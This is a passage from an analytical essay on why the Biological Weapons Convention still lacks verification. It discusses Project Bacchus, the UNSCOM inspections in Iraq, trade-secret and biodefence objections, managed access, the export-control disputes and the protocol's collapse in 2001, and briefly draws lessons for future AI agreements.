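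Distinguishability is how easily one can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military and civilian versions differ physically, whether states develop them differently, whether states deploy them differently, and how long converting one into the other takes. A warship scores well because its size, shape and materials set it apart from a cargo vessel. Biotechnology tends to score badly, partly because some of the agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic. Ward's plant, which switches to weapons work after a decision to attack, would also score badly on conversion time.

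Integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. Inspectors who examine a highly integrated technology may learn about many things unrelated to the agreement.

When distinguishability is low, governments need more monitoring to detect a violation, and the same monitoring reveals more of the inspected country's secrets if integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe combine the two properties to make predictions, which they compare with the history of 24 military technologies.

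| | Civilian and military uses are easy to tell apart | Civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects for agreement, as with long-range ballistic missiles | Agreement needs intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate, as with nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Agreement is possible if inspectors' access is limited, as with aircraft and naval vessels | A "dead zone" in which agreements almost always fail, as with drones and cyber weapons |

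On this account, nuclear inspections work even though peaceful and military nuclear activities are hard to tell apart, because an atomic energy programme is fairly isolated from everything else. A government can therefore let inspectors in without exposing the rest of its forces or industry.

Biology does not fit neatly into one cell of Vaynman and Volpe's framework. They describe biological warfare agents as a niche military technology, confined to specialised units, but related civilian technology is everywhere. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies their framework to a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a building full of unrelated commercial processes. Biology therefore has the detection problem of the dead zone and at least the commercial half of its disclosure problem. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments worry somewhat more about military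 secrets than economic ones, so by their reasoning biology should be a little easier than drones.

The chemical industry makes it hard to explain the BWC's lack of verification solely by biology's integration into the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe describe chemistry as similarly integrated, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. One possible reason is that chemical weapons work is easier to distinguish from civilian work, as Mahley's point about recognisable plants implies. Politics may also explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe say that technology does not determine whether states cooperate, and they isolate its effect by assuming that everything else is equal.

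Because illicit work is hard to distinguish from legitimate work, inspections also produce false alarms. Suppose that one of 500 sites is illicit, that inspectors recognise it 20% of the time, and that they wrongly suspect an innocent site 2% of the time. Visiting all 500 would produce about ten false alarms and an average of 0.2 true ones. Without other evidence, the chance that a suspicious finding was a real violation would therefore be about 2%. Inspectors could recognise illicit sites more often by being more suspicious, but they would also accuse more innocent ones.

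### Project Bacchus

In the late 1990s, the Pentagon tested how easily a small biological weapons plant could be detected. Its Defense Threat Reduction Agency built one in a disused recreation hall on the Nevada Test Site, a former nuclear testing ground. The experiment is usually called Project Bacchus, an acronym that sources spell and expand in different ways.

The team bought commercially available equipment and made harmless bacteria that behave somewhat like anthrax. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) reports that there were two tests, in November 1999 and August 2000, and that the cost was $1.6 million. An agency spokeswoman, Major Linda Ritchie, said the staff were looking for "signatures", changes in activity from which an outsider could work out what was happening in the building. *Nevada Test Site*, a page on the defence website GlobalSecurity.org, describes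 the plant as a target for sensors on the ground, in aircraft and in space.

The experiment shows that a small team could build such a plant cheaply, though Ritchie added that the work took some technical knowledge and that someone like her, without any, would struggle. It is much less clear whether the sensors detected anything. Ritchie would not tell AlterNet whether they had found any signatures, because the agency had classified the answer, and the GlobalSecurity.org page also treats the results as unknown to the public. Emptywheel's *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011) quotes a more definite passage from another publication, which describes the study as concluding that American intelligence would find such a plant extremely difficult, if not impossible, to detect. This is a second-hand report of a secret finding, so it should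 not carry much weight.

Even if that report is accurate, Bacchus tested surveillance from outside, so it helps show how likely intelligence is to lead investigators to a small site, not what they would recognise once they got there. The plant was also tiny and unusually well hidden, in a closed government area with no neighbours to ask questions. The same GlobalSecurity.org page lists more conventional signs of a national programme, such as research facilities under military control, far more vaccine production than the country needs, and purchases of dual-use equipment. A government trying to arm its forces would have more trouble avoiding these signs than a few people working in a recreation hall would.

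### The UN inspectors in Iraq

Iraq is the only country whose biological facilities international inspectors have monitored for years. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its biological weapons and accept inspections by the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). The Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare what it had, and UNSCOM could demand urgent access to any site. UNSCOM's inspectors had far more power than inspectors would have had under the draft protocol. Sanctions also gave Iraq a strong reason to satisfy them.

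Iraq denied ever having an offensive programme. In later declarations, it admitted only to defensive research by ten people between 1985 and 1990. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, which compiles extracts from the commission's reports, shows how that account proved false.

Some early inspections failed to expose Iraq's biological weapons work. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Robinson, 2007) describes an April 1994 inspection in which a team of 21 people visited 30 sites in under three weeks, including a factory called Al Hakam. Former UNSCOM official Tim Trevan later wrote that the team's internal report concluded that Al Hakam could not be used for biological weapons because it lacked the proper containment. The report also cleared other sites, including a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Daura, and stated that UNSCOM now knew everything important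 about Iraqi biology. Some members of the team were furious. Iraq later admitted that it had built Al Hakam solely for biological weapons, and inspectors identified equipment at Daura that Iraq had used for the same purpose.

UNSCOM's breakthrough came from trade records. In the autumn of 1994, its analysts tried to account for all the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired. Laboratories use growth media to grow microorganisms, and hospitals need small amounts to diagnose infections. By the government's own figures, Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, but an Iraqi procurement agency had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988 alone.

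Iraq explained this as a one-off mistake in ordering for hospitals. At the declared rate of use, the hospitals would have needed about 195 years to use it up. The manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years, in which time the hospitals could have used at most 1,000 kilograms. The order also left out the types that hospitals used most. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* adds that inspectors proved that some of the supporting documents were forged.

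Inspectors then looked for the material itself. Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of it before 1991, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. The monitoring team found 22 tonnes unused, and Iraq claimed that hospitals had consumed the other 20. A former inspector quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* said that no hospital anywhere could use that much in a lifetime.

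The inspectors also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis, and other governments supplied documents that supported their conclusions, according to a summary of UNSCOM's report in the legal database vLex. When UNSCOM confronted Iraq in February 1995, Iraq still denied everything. That spring at least two members of the Security Council were pressing for an end to sanctions, but the evidence about growth media persuaded them that Iraq was hiding a large programme. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only in August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had supervised its military industries, left the country.

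This complicates the usual claim that nuclear inspectors' accounting methods don't work for biology. Although UNSCOM could not account for the bacteria themselves, it could account for the growth media used to grow them. The method worked because Iraq had so little legitimate biotechnology. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved* quotes UNSCOM's final report as saying that the imports had no civilian use in an industry as limited as Iraq's. In a country with a large pharmaceutical industry, an extra 39 tonnes might have looked like ordinary commercial purchases. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, biotechnology was much less integrated into Iraq's economy than into America's.

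UNSCOM's accounting was better at showing that Iraq's declarations were false than at establishing what Iraq had actually produced. UNSCOM thought that Iraq might have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it admitted. In July 1998, seven years after inspections began, international experts concluded that they could not verify Iraq's latest declaration. By then, UNSCOM had proposed concentrating on the munitions instead, because they have fewer innocent explanations than the biological material inside them.

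UNSCOM also monitored Iraq to stop it from restarting its biological weapons programme. Full monitoring began in April 1995 at 79 sites, including breweries and university laboratories, and by 1998 Iraq was filing declarations for 91. Inspectors tagged 1,335 pieces of equipment, installed cameras at selected sites and usually arrived without notice. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who ran the system, argues in a 2022 paper, summarised by The Trench, that the monitoring deterred Iraq from resuming the work. Nobody has found evidence of prohibited biological activity in Iraq during those years. Deterrence would explain this, but so would a decision by Iraq to stop for other reasons, such as the sanctions.

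Eleven inspectors covered the 91 Iraqi sites in 1998. At the same ratio, 10,000 American sites would need about 1,200 inspectors, nearly five times the planned staff of the protocol's organisation. These figures support Mahley's statement to the Ad Hoc Group that no one there was willing to consider an inspectorate of the necessary size.

### Testing inspectors against a known answer

Much of the disagreement is about the value of *q*, which trial inspections could measure. The organisers would hide simulated weapons work at some of several sites and send in teams that did not know which ones. They would record how often the teams found the hidden work and how often they accused an innocent site, then vary how much notice and access the teams had to see what made a difference. A cooperative visit to an honest laboratory tests whether inspectors can work without too much disruption, not how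 often they would find hidden work.

The April 1994 visit in Iraq was an accidental trial of this kind, because the truth about the sites later came out. The team had three weeks and broad legal powers, but its report was wrong about at least two of the sites. This was one inspection by one team, before UNSCOM had analysed the import records, so it cannot establish a general rate. It shows that trained people can inspect a weapons plant and wrongly clear it. Later teams with the same powers and better information did not make the same mistake about Al Hakam, which suggests that *q* depends heavily on what inspectors know before they arrive.

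Bacchus was well designed to test remote sensors, with a known target and a question that could be answered with sensor data, but the result was never made public. In 2022, Revill and colleagues were still calling for laboratory tests and field exercises of any mechanism for investigating compliance with the BWC.

Revill and colleagues also think the available tools have improved since the VEREX experts assessed 21 possible measures in the early 1990s. Commercial satellites could then make out objects about five to ten metres across, and the best now resolve 30 centimetres. Genetic sequencing can identify every pathogen in a sample, including ones nobody was looking for, and may reveal whether someone has engineered them. Investigators can also search scientific publications and trade databases for oddities at little cost. But some modern plants can switch quickly from one product to another,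 which makes their layout less informative. Revill and colleagues also warn against expecting much from any of these tools when the illicit work is small in scale. They see more promise in combining several sources, as UNSCOM did, than in any single detector.

### Whether a cheat has to expect to be caught

Ward recalls that the Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verifying the BWC, but concluded that a protocol could still deter violations by making biological activity more open. Under a protocol, a government that wanted to cheat would have to avoid its best-known facilities, invent explanations for its purchases and keep more people quiet. These steps would cost money and slow the work down even if inspectors never found anything.

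Daley similarly argues that, in verification generally, monitors cannot prove that no one is cheating and should aim to detect serious violations early enough to respond. How much doubt to accept is a political choice. Daley gives the example of the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and neither number was based on seismology.

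The deterrence argument still depends on a real chance of detection. Suppose a government gains *G* from a successful secret programme and loses *L* if others discover it, which happens with probability *P*. The government benefits on average from cheating unless *L*/*G* is greater than (1 − *P*)/*P*. To deter it, the loss would have to be about 108 times the gain with the 0.9% chance from random visits, but only a little over five times the gain with the 16% chance from the example that includes a tip-off. Real governments do not calculate this precisely, and some may fear exposure far more than the formula implies. But Mahley was probably right that random visits to a short list of sites would deter very little by themselves. His case for rejecting a draft that also provided for investigations was much weaker.

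Several governments wanted above all to weaken those investigations. According to Ward, Russia and China demanded the removal of investigations into suspicious outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted the right to refuse any challenge on national security grounds.

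## Trade secrets and biodefence secrets

Pakistan's demand was an extreme expression of a common worry, that inspectors looking for weapons would also see valuable information unrelated to weapons. The United States had a lot to protect because it had the world's largest biotechnology industry and, according to Mahley, the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks. Mahley complained that another delegation had just called trade secrets "the concern of only a few advanced countries" and asked the group to delete every reference to them.

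### What a visitor could learn

Some of a company's most sensitive information is visible to anyone inside its plant. In the speech published by International Information Programs, Mahley explained that a plant's total capacity reveals the size of its market and its potential profit, and that the ordinary arrangement of its equipment may be why it is more efficient than its rivals. A company can cover a control panel, but it would struggle to hide the number of fermenters in a hall. A visitor who counts them, estimates their volume and knows roughly how long a batch takes can work out the plant's yearly output.

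Strains of microbes are a more serious problem. A company may spend years developing a bacterium that produces unusually large amounts of a drug. Whereas a sample from a chemical plant may reveal what the plant makes, a sample from a biological plant may contain the live organism that makes it. In a November 1999 law, the US Congress noted that one strain can represent a large share of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

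Defence laboratories have a different kind of secret, the gaps in a country's defences. An enemy who learns which germs an army's detectors recognise can attack with one they miss. Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, told Congress in September 2000 that one of three aims of American policy on declarations was to avoid revealing such gaps in the defences of the United States and its allies (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001).

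### The Russian visits to Pfizer

American drug companies had some experience of foreign inspectors before the Ad Hoc Group first met. After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States pressed Moscow to open Biopreparat's laboratories, and a joint team visited four of them in January 1991. Moscow wanted visits in return, and in September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States concluded the Trilateral Agreement, which provided for visits in all three countries. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes what followed, drawing on David Kelly's position as a British government microbiologist who took part in every visit.

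In February 1994 a Russian team visited two Pfizer sites on 48 hours' notice. One, at Vigo in Indiana, was a long-derelict plant built during the Second World War to make anthrax weapons. The other was at Groton in Connecticut. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it admitted the Russians only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thinks the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's business. Even so, he reports that the affair shocked the American drug industry, which still felt the effects in 2002.

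A month later the Russians went to Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of making anthrax. The company had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. With help from Foreign Office and Ministry of Defence advisers, it easily handled the Russians' requests and showed that it had never done prohibited work. One case is too little to judge British industry as a whole, but it suggests that a firm with expert help can satisfy inspectors without much trouble.

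Kelly considers the reaction of Pfizer, and later of the industry's trade association, a "contributory factor" in the American rejection of the protocol, citing another scholar's work for this claim. He had first-hand knowledge of the visits but was not involved in the American decision.

### What the drug industry would accept

The trade association was the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA). One of its officials set out its general position in *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests in the Negotiation* (Woollett, 1998). PhRMA supported a protocol in principle and offered technical advice. It accepted that its members' technology could also make weapons, and therefore insisted on due process and a presumption of innocence. Its main fears were the loss of confidential business information, undeserved damage to companies' reputations and expensive new regulation.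 The fear about reputations was reasonable even for a company with nothing to hide, because a visit from biological weapons inspectors could make the news whatever they found.

By August 2000 PhRMA had published a more detailed position jointly with the FAS working group on biological weapons, which was much keener on inspections. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) explains that both groups supported yearly declarations, as well as investigations prompted by evidence of a violation. They disagreed about visits to companies that nobody had accused. FAS considered these visits essential, but PhRMA opposed them, even to clear up questions about a declaration, because it thought the risk to secrets and reputations outweighed their value.

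The two groups also agreed on what American law should say if the United States joined a protocol:

- The manager of a private site, not the government, would decide what inspectors could see.
- The company would help to prepare the declaration of its own site, and the government could not submit it without the company's approval.
- Companies could comment on people nominated as inspectors.
- Everyone taking part in a visit would sign a confidentiality agreement based on normal commercial terms.

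They argued that a manager knows which information is confidential and how to answer an inspector's question without revealing it. They also thought this arrangement would comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

The Pfizer visits probably made the industry more alert and more hostile, but PhRMA might well have accepted investigations and opposed random visits even without that experience. A simpler reason for this position is that investigations would be rare and would fall on suspects, while a random visit could happen to any declared company. The position also fits the Pfizer case, because Kelly regards the Russian suspicions as a response to Western accusations, and a rule requiring evidence and a vote would have made such tit-for-tat visits harder to arrange.

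PhRMA's public role then became harder to follow. It declined to testify at the September 2000 hearing, and the subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, complained of its "timidity". In May 2001 Democracy Now! named drug and biotechnology companies among the most powerful opponents of the protocol. Barbara Rosenberg, who chaired the FAS working group, told Congress in June that the United States had added new objections that year. According to her *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*, one of the new objections was to declaring any production facilities outside government. PhRMA had not gone that far in August 2000, when it accepted declarations. Either the industry had hardened its position or the new administration had its own reasons for objecting.

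Mahley told reporters in the *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that it was "incorrect" to attribute the decision to drug company lobbying, and that it rested on an assessment by every relevant agency. An official would probably say this whether or not it was true, but Ward reports that the United States had come to support random visits as a way to increase openness, although PhRMA opposed them. The industry therefore did not simply dictate American policy, at least under Clinton. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Weapons* (2001), dated the day before Mahley's speech, lists trade secrets as one of several disputes that had stalled the talks, along with technology assistance and whether the checks would work at all.

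### The biodefence objection

Biodefence is awkward for any inspection system because it closely resembles weapons work. A laboratory needs a dangerous germ to test a vaccine against it, and may need to spray germs into a chamber to test a mask or a detector. Although defence laboratories have especially good reasons to keep outsiders away, other governments therefore have good reason to want to inspect them.

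Mahley thought no rule on declarations could solve this, because a partial one would leave a hostile government places to hide and a complete one would make the risk to American secrets "truly unbearable". The programme was also growing. Koch told Congress that the Pentagon planned to spend well over $5 billion on defence against chemical and biological weapons between 2002 and 2007, in government, contractor and university facilities.

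In reply to the first half of this argument, Rosenberg pointed out that the draft contained exemptions for defence facilities because the United States had asked for them. Britain and other allies had wanted stronger rules. Mahley was criticising a gap that his own government had helped to create. His argument was still consistent, since he believed that closing the gap would make the other problem worse. But it was hard on the allies who had weakened their proposals to keep the United States in the talks.

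On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, the New York Times reported that secret American research was testing the limits of the treaty. The projects included the Nevada germ plant of Project Bacchus, a CIA model of a Soviet germ bomb and a plan to make a genetically altered form of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed. The stated purpose was defensive. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports, citing diplomatic sources, that the United States had left the work out of its yearly confidence-building declarations.

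Critics linked these projects to the rejection of the protocol. This is plausible because the protocol would have turned a political promise to report biodefence work into a legal duty, and other countries could have demanded an explanation for any omissions. But American negotiators had been resisting broad declarations of biodefence for years, so the projects cannot fully explain the rejection. The projects also show why other governments might want such declarations, since the United States would surely have wanted to investigate if Russia had secretly built a germ bomb and called it defensive.

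### The trade-off between reassurance and exposure

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Andrew Coe offer a general explanation of why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises it, a state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses in the adversary that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when a government cannot learn enough from outside and when permitted and prohibited work take place in the same buildings, and both are usually true of biology.

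A little notation makes the condition for a deal clearer. Let *a* be the amount of access, *R*(*a*) the reassurance it gives the inspecting side and *E*(*a*) the harm it does to the host by exposing secrets. Both rise as access increases. The inspecting side wants reassurance of at least *R*\*, and the host will tolerate harm of at most *E*\*. A deal requires some level of access for which:

*R*(*a*) ≥ *R*\* and *E*(*a*) ≤ *E*\*

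Suppose inspectors need at least three days in a plant to be satisfied, and the company can protect its secrets for at most two. No length of visit will satisfy both, even if the company is innocent and the inspectors are honest. If better procedures let the company protect its secrets for four days, a visit of three or four days would satisfy both. In a treaty between many countries the condition is stricter, because each government both inspects and hosts inspections, and the same rules have to suit it in both roles.

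Mahley held that no amount of access to biological sites would give enough reassurance. If so, it would make little sense to risk even a minor secret. His opponents set *R*\* lower. Rosenberg agreed that no regime could detect violations with high confidence, but thought that a greater risk of exposure would deter some cheats and that this deterrence was worth having. Much of the argument over secrets was therefore about the benefits of inspection, since people who expected little from a visit were less willing to risk secrets for it.

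Investigations of suspected sites seem more likely to find violations, since inspectors have a lead to follow. They also seem to put fewer trade secrets at risk, since most companies never have to let inspectors in. Mahley told reporters that such investigations might have some value if they could focus on especially suspicious places, but he did not think the draft protocol would let them work effectively.

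### Managed access

The draft protocol's main answer was managed access, which was meant to expose fewer secrets without losing too much reassurance about compliance. For example, a company that refused to show inspectors its fermenter settings might instead offer records of what it had bought and sold.

Klotz and colleagues explain that the rules for managed access came almost unchanged from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The American chemical industry had helped to write those rules and had supported that treaty's ratification, so an industry with valuable secrets could evidently accept inspections. PhRMA's best reply was that chemical companies did not have to worry about someone stealing a living strain. The draft largely met this objection by ruling out sampling during ordinary visits. Rosenberg argued that it protected confidential information better than the chemical treaty did,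 although the two covered many of the same sites. Most drugs are made by chemical synthesis, so drug companies already had to declare plants above a certain size to the chemical inspectorate. Facilities that handled toxins, including some in the American biodefence programme, would have come under both treaties.

Tóth's text contained many protections, but it would still have sent visitors to some companies that nobody suspected, and Mahley argued that the visitors could draw conclusions from whatever they saw. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) therefore overstates its case on trade secrets when it maintains that several of the concerns in Mahley's speech had "no basis" in the text.

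Koch counted 270 on-site activities at Pentagon facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention between April 1997 and August 2000. To the best of her department's knowledge, none had disclosed sensitive information. She expected a biological protocol on American terms to protect national security information at least as well, and at lower cost. But 160 of the 270 activities were rotations of staff who monitored the destruction of chemical weapons, and nearly all the rest were inspections of old production plants and stockpiles. Such sites probably have fewer valuable secrets than a laboratory developing a new vaccine. The department also could not have reported leaks it had not detected.

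Trial visits to working biological plants would have been better evidence. The 1999 law proposed holding a series of them during the negotiations and afterwards. In November 2004, more than three years after the talks collapsed, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published plans for trial inspections at industrial sites, which it had recruited over a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to write (CSIS, 2004). The trials would test the ideas of an earlier group of industry experts, who had challenged the prevailing view that effective monitoring must compromise trade or defence secrets. A good trial would measure how much confidential information leaks as well as how well inspectors detect violations. For instance, specialists from a rival company could read the inspectors' notes afterwards and try to estimate the plant's output, while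 the host checked their answer.

The trilateral visits had already shown that rules meant to protect honest hosts can also help a host hide violations. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the communiqué of September 1992 promised visits with unlimited access, samples, interviews, and audio and video recording, as long as they respected confidential information. By May 1993 the three governments had agreed rules on proprietary information that limited recording and sampling and introduced managed access. Further rules in 1994 limited visits to two days. In an interview published by the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), David Franz, an American participant, recalled that the negotiators met in Moscow in October 1994 and bargained over how many laboratories each side could visit, how many inspectors could come, what a host could cover up and what it had to show.

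A weapons laboratory can hide its work using the same rules that let Pfizer keep inspectors out of a room to protect trade secrets. During the January 1991 visits, before these rules existed, officials at Obolensk used quarantine as an excuse to keep the team out of plague laboratories and aerosol test chambers. At two sites visited later, Russia used a narrow legal definition of a facility to keep visitors out of neighbouring buildings. The teams that visited Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk in 1993 and 1994 still found signs of weapons work after 1975, including hardened production buildings and space for lines to fill weapons. Defectors had told them what to look for. The visits were useful despite managed access, although the teams did not find conclusive proof.

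Mahley objected that shielding things under managed access invites false accusations, which could damage a company's business before it had time to refute them. Kelly also warns that abuse of managed access can create suspicion. In his experience, inspectors judged what they could not see partly by whether they believed their hosts' explanations, so managed access needed a high level of cooperation.

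A company's refusal to show inspectors a room is stronger evidence of wrongdoing when innocent companies rarely refuse. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a site is illicit, and that an illicit site would refuse to show a certain room 90% of the time. A refusal should raise their estimate to 69% if innocent companies refuse 10% of the time, but only to 22% if innocent companies refuse 80% of the time. Companies could therefore make refusals look less suspicious by refusing routinely, but inspectors would then learn almost nothing from a refusal and would need other evidence.

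## Why the treaty still has no verification

The United States rejected the protocol in 2001 partly because it feared for trade and defence secrets. That fear explains much less well why the treaty still had no inspectors in October 2026, after Democrats and Republicans had each won the White House more than once.

People who worked on the protocol disagree about why it failed. Mahley thought no inspectorate could verify biology. Pearson and colleagues blamed the US government and called its decision a "huge mistake" based on "illogical assessments". Ward blames the 1994 mandate, which in his view let Russia, Iran and others make demands that would have prevented any agreement worth having.

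The lesson for AI depends on which explanation is right. If the treaty lacks verification because biology is hard to check, AI negotiators should look for something easier to check. If it lacks verification because the United States opposed it, they should worry about opposition from the country with the largest AI industry, whatever they decide to check. If Ward is right, they should pay most attention to what else governments try to get out of the negotiation.

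### What other governments wanted in return

The 1994 conference worked by consensus, so the Ad Hoc Group's mandate had to include something for everyone. It covered four subjects: measures to promote compliance, confidence-building measures, "definitions of terms and objective criteria", and Article X, under which parties promise to share biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. According to Ward, Western governments cared most about compliance, Russia made its support conditional on definitions, and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on Article X.

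In 1995 Russia proposed to define more than a dozen of the treaty's terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". An exasperated Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted threshold quantities for germs and toxins, and any facility that held less than the threshold would have counted as compliant. This would have replaced the treaty's test of purpose with a test of quantity, which makes little sense for germs because a small stock can be grown into a large one. A government acting in good faith might still like such a rule, since its laboratories would know exactly how much they could keep.

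Ward suspects that Russia wanted to protect a weapons programme that was still running. He infers this from Russia's proposals and offers no direct evidence, but its proposals on investigations fit his suspicion. Russia first wanted investigations to require authorisation from the Security Council alone, where it has a veto. It later suggested a long review by experts and member states that would have excluded evidence from defectors such as Pasechnik and Alibek. Without their testimony, outsiders would have known little about Biopreparat.

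The Non-Aligned countries mostly wanted help with development. They proposed that rich countries be legally required to help pay for new laboratories, research institutes and vaccine plants in poor ones. In 1999 they proposed that the organisation cut its random visits whenever requests for technical assistance visits exceeded the planned number. With enough requests, inspectors would have made no random visits that year. Tóth's text prevented this by reserving at least 60 visits a year for random selection. Iran also led a proposal for a committee to review how well Western countries were providing aid. Western governments reluctantly accepted the idea of a committee but not the majority voting that would have let developing countries control it.

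The parties argued about Article X for so long partly because it is vague. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University point out that without a protocol, each country decides for itself what the article covers and what counts as complying with it.

### The dispute over export controls

Article III forbids parties to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Western governments apply it by requiring a licence to export certain germs and equipment, and they coordinate these rules through the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries with common control lists. Many developing countries thought these controls broke the promise in Article X. They had no say in the lists, and a country that only wanted to make vaccines could be refused equipment because of a secret suspicion it could not answer.

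Iran, India, Pakistan and China were the main drafters of a plan to replace this system. It would have required an exporting country to grant a licence whenever the buyer's government gave assurances that the goods were for permitted purposes. If the exporter had doubts, the two sides would have consulted. If it still refused, the buyer could have appealed to a panel of independent experts, whose majority decision would have bound both countries. Members would also have had to abolish existing arrangements such as the Australia Group.

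Ward explains why Western governments could not accept this. To defend a refusal, an exporter would have had to show the panel that the buyer was working on biological weapons, which might mean revealing secret intelligence and how it was obtained. The exporter would also have had to explain why it had not requested an investigation. If an investigation had already found nothing conclusive, the buyer would have claimed that this proved its innocence.

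The export dispute was tied to the problem of detection. Under the proposal, a suspect government could have used a clean inspection to help it buy fermenters, even though a clean inspection is poor evidence of innocence. Weak inspections would then have been worse than none, at least for a government that relied on export controls to slow its rivals.

Ward thinks that Iran wanted restricted equipment for its own weapons programme and that all four authors also hoped to weaken controls on nuclear technology. These motives may have been real, but they cannot explain every country's objection to the controls. In May 2001, nine countries, including Mexico, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, signed a joint statement demanding export guidelines negotiated by all parties. Ward does not accuse those three of having biological weapons. Mexico and India, another signatory, later changed their minds and joined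 the Australia Group, Mexico in 2013 and India in 2018.

### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

By May 2001 the negotiations showed many signs of trouble. Russia complained that Tóth's text lacked the definitions and criteria in the mandate. Iran indicated that there would be no protocol until the parties settled the dispute over exports. On 4 May a group including China, Pakistan and Iran listed "wide differences" on many subjects and called for a return to the heavily bracketed rolling text. Any one of these governments could have blocked a consensus. Ward concludes that the West would eventually have had to choose between a harmful protocol and none.

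By July, however, almost every delegation backed Tóth's text as the basis for a decision. Pearson and colleagues treat this as evidence that a protocol was within reach. The delegations that had doubts in May may have softened, or they may have been counting on the United States to reject the text. Nobody can tell which, because the United States ended the talks before any delegation had to accept a clause it disliked.

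Ward's own account of earlier negotiations gives a reason to doubt that failure was certain. Late in the talks on chemical weapons and on nuclear tests, China and the more radical Non-Aligned countries also attacked the chairman's text. They won further concessions, and both negotiations produced a treaty. Ward says that the discontent in 2001 was wider and stronger than anything before it. He may be right, but he left the delegation in February, before Tóth released his draft.

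Ward also partly blames Washington. From 1995 to 2000, American agencies fought over whether to model the protocol on the Chemical Weapons Convention or make it much smaller. The European Union favoured the chemical model and hoped that its allies within the American government would win. Meanwhile, Western countries could not agree on a common response to Russia and Iran. If they had been united, they might have contained the two countries' demands, as Western governments had done in earlier talks.

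The Bradford academics are most persuasive when they point out inconsistencies in the American case. In November 2001, Bolton accused several parties of violating the treaty, but the United States had not taken those accusations to a formal consultative meeting, though Cuba had taken its own complaint to one in 1997. A journalist repeatedly asked him whether the United States would do so, and got no answer. On 1 November, President Bush had also proposed a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks, so his administration evidently saw some value in sending investigators.

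Pearson and colleagues are less persuasive about countries that cheat. Bolton said the protocol would give violators a "safe harbor", because they could join, hide their weapons work and claim to be in good standing. Pearson and colleagues answered that such countries probably would not join, since the protocol would raise their risk of exposure. But if the most suspect countries stayed out, the organisation would mostly visit countries that nobody suspected, which was close to Mahley's original complaint. Refusing to join might have drawn suspicion, but Russia and China would have had an easy excuse as long as the United States stayed out too.

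### The Senate

A president can sign a treaty, but the United States cannot ratify it without the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all of them vote. The Senate was almost evenly split between the parties in 2001, so even with every Democrat's support, the protocol would have needed about 17 Republican votes, and the Republican administration opposed it.

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, so inspections of private industry did not necessarily prevent a treaty's approval. But two years later it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 in favour and 51 against. The biological protocol would have been harder to get through the Senate than the chemical treaty because the chemical industry had supported inspections, whereas PhRMA opposed random visits.

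Mahley (2009), in *Controlling the BW Genie*, raises a problem that would have affected every country. He argues the talks showed that no set of "objective criteria" for biology could stay valid long enough for a useful number of countries to ratify it, and that the parties would have had to keep amending whatever they agreed. This is a good argument against the Russian thresholds but a weaker one against Tóth's text, which kept the treaty's purpose test. The parties would still have had to update that text's list of agents and its conditions for declarations.

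The Senate could have kept the United States out of the protocol, but it could not have stopped 65 other countries from bringing it into force. The prospect of a long Senate fight also does not explain why the Bush administration opposed further negotiation instead of letting others finish the text and declining to sign. At most, it made a protocol that the administration already disliked seem even less worth pursuing.

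### From yearly meetings to a new working group

When the suspended Review Conference resumed in November 2002, the parties settled for yearly meetings on limited subjects. The 2008 meeting dealt with the security of dangerous germs and oversight of biotechnology, and 97 of the treaty's 163 parties attended, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC States Address Safety, Security Measures*. The 2009 meeting dealt with disease surveillance. The purpose was to promote "common understanding and effective action", according to UN Geneva's *Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties Concludes in Geneva* (2009). The subjects were useful, but the parties were not negotiating ways to verify compliance.

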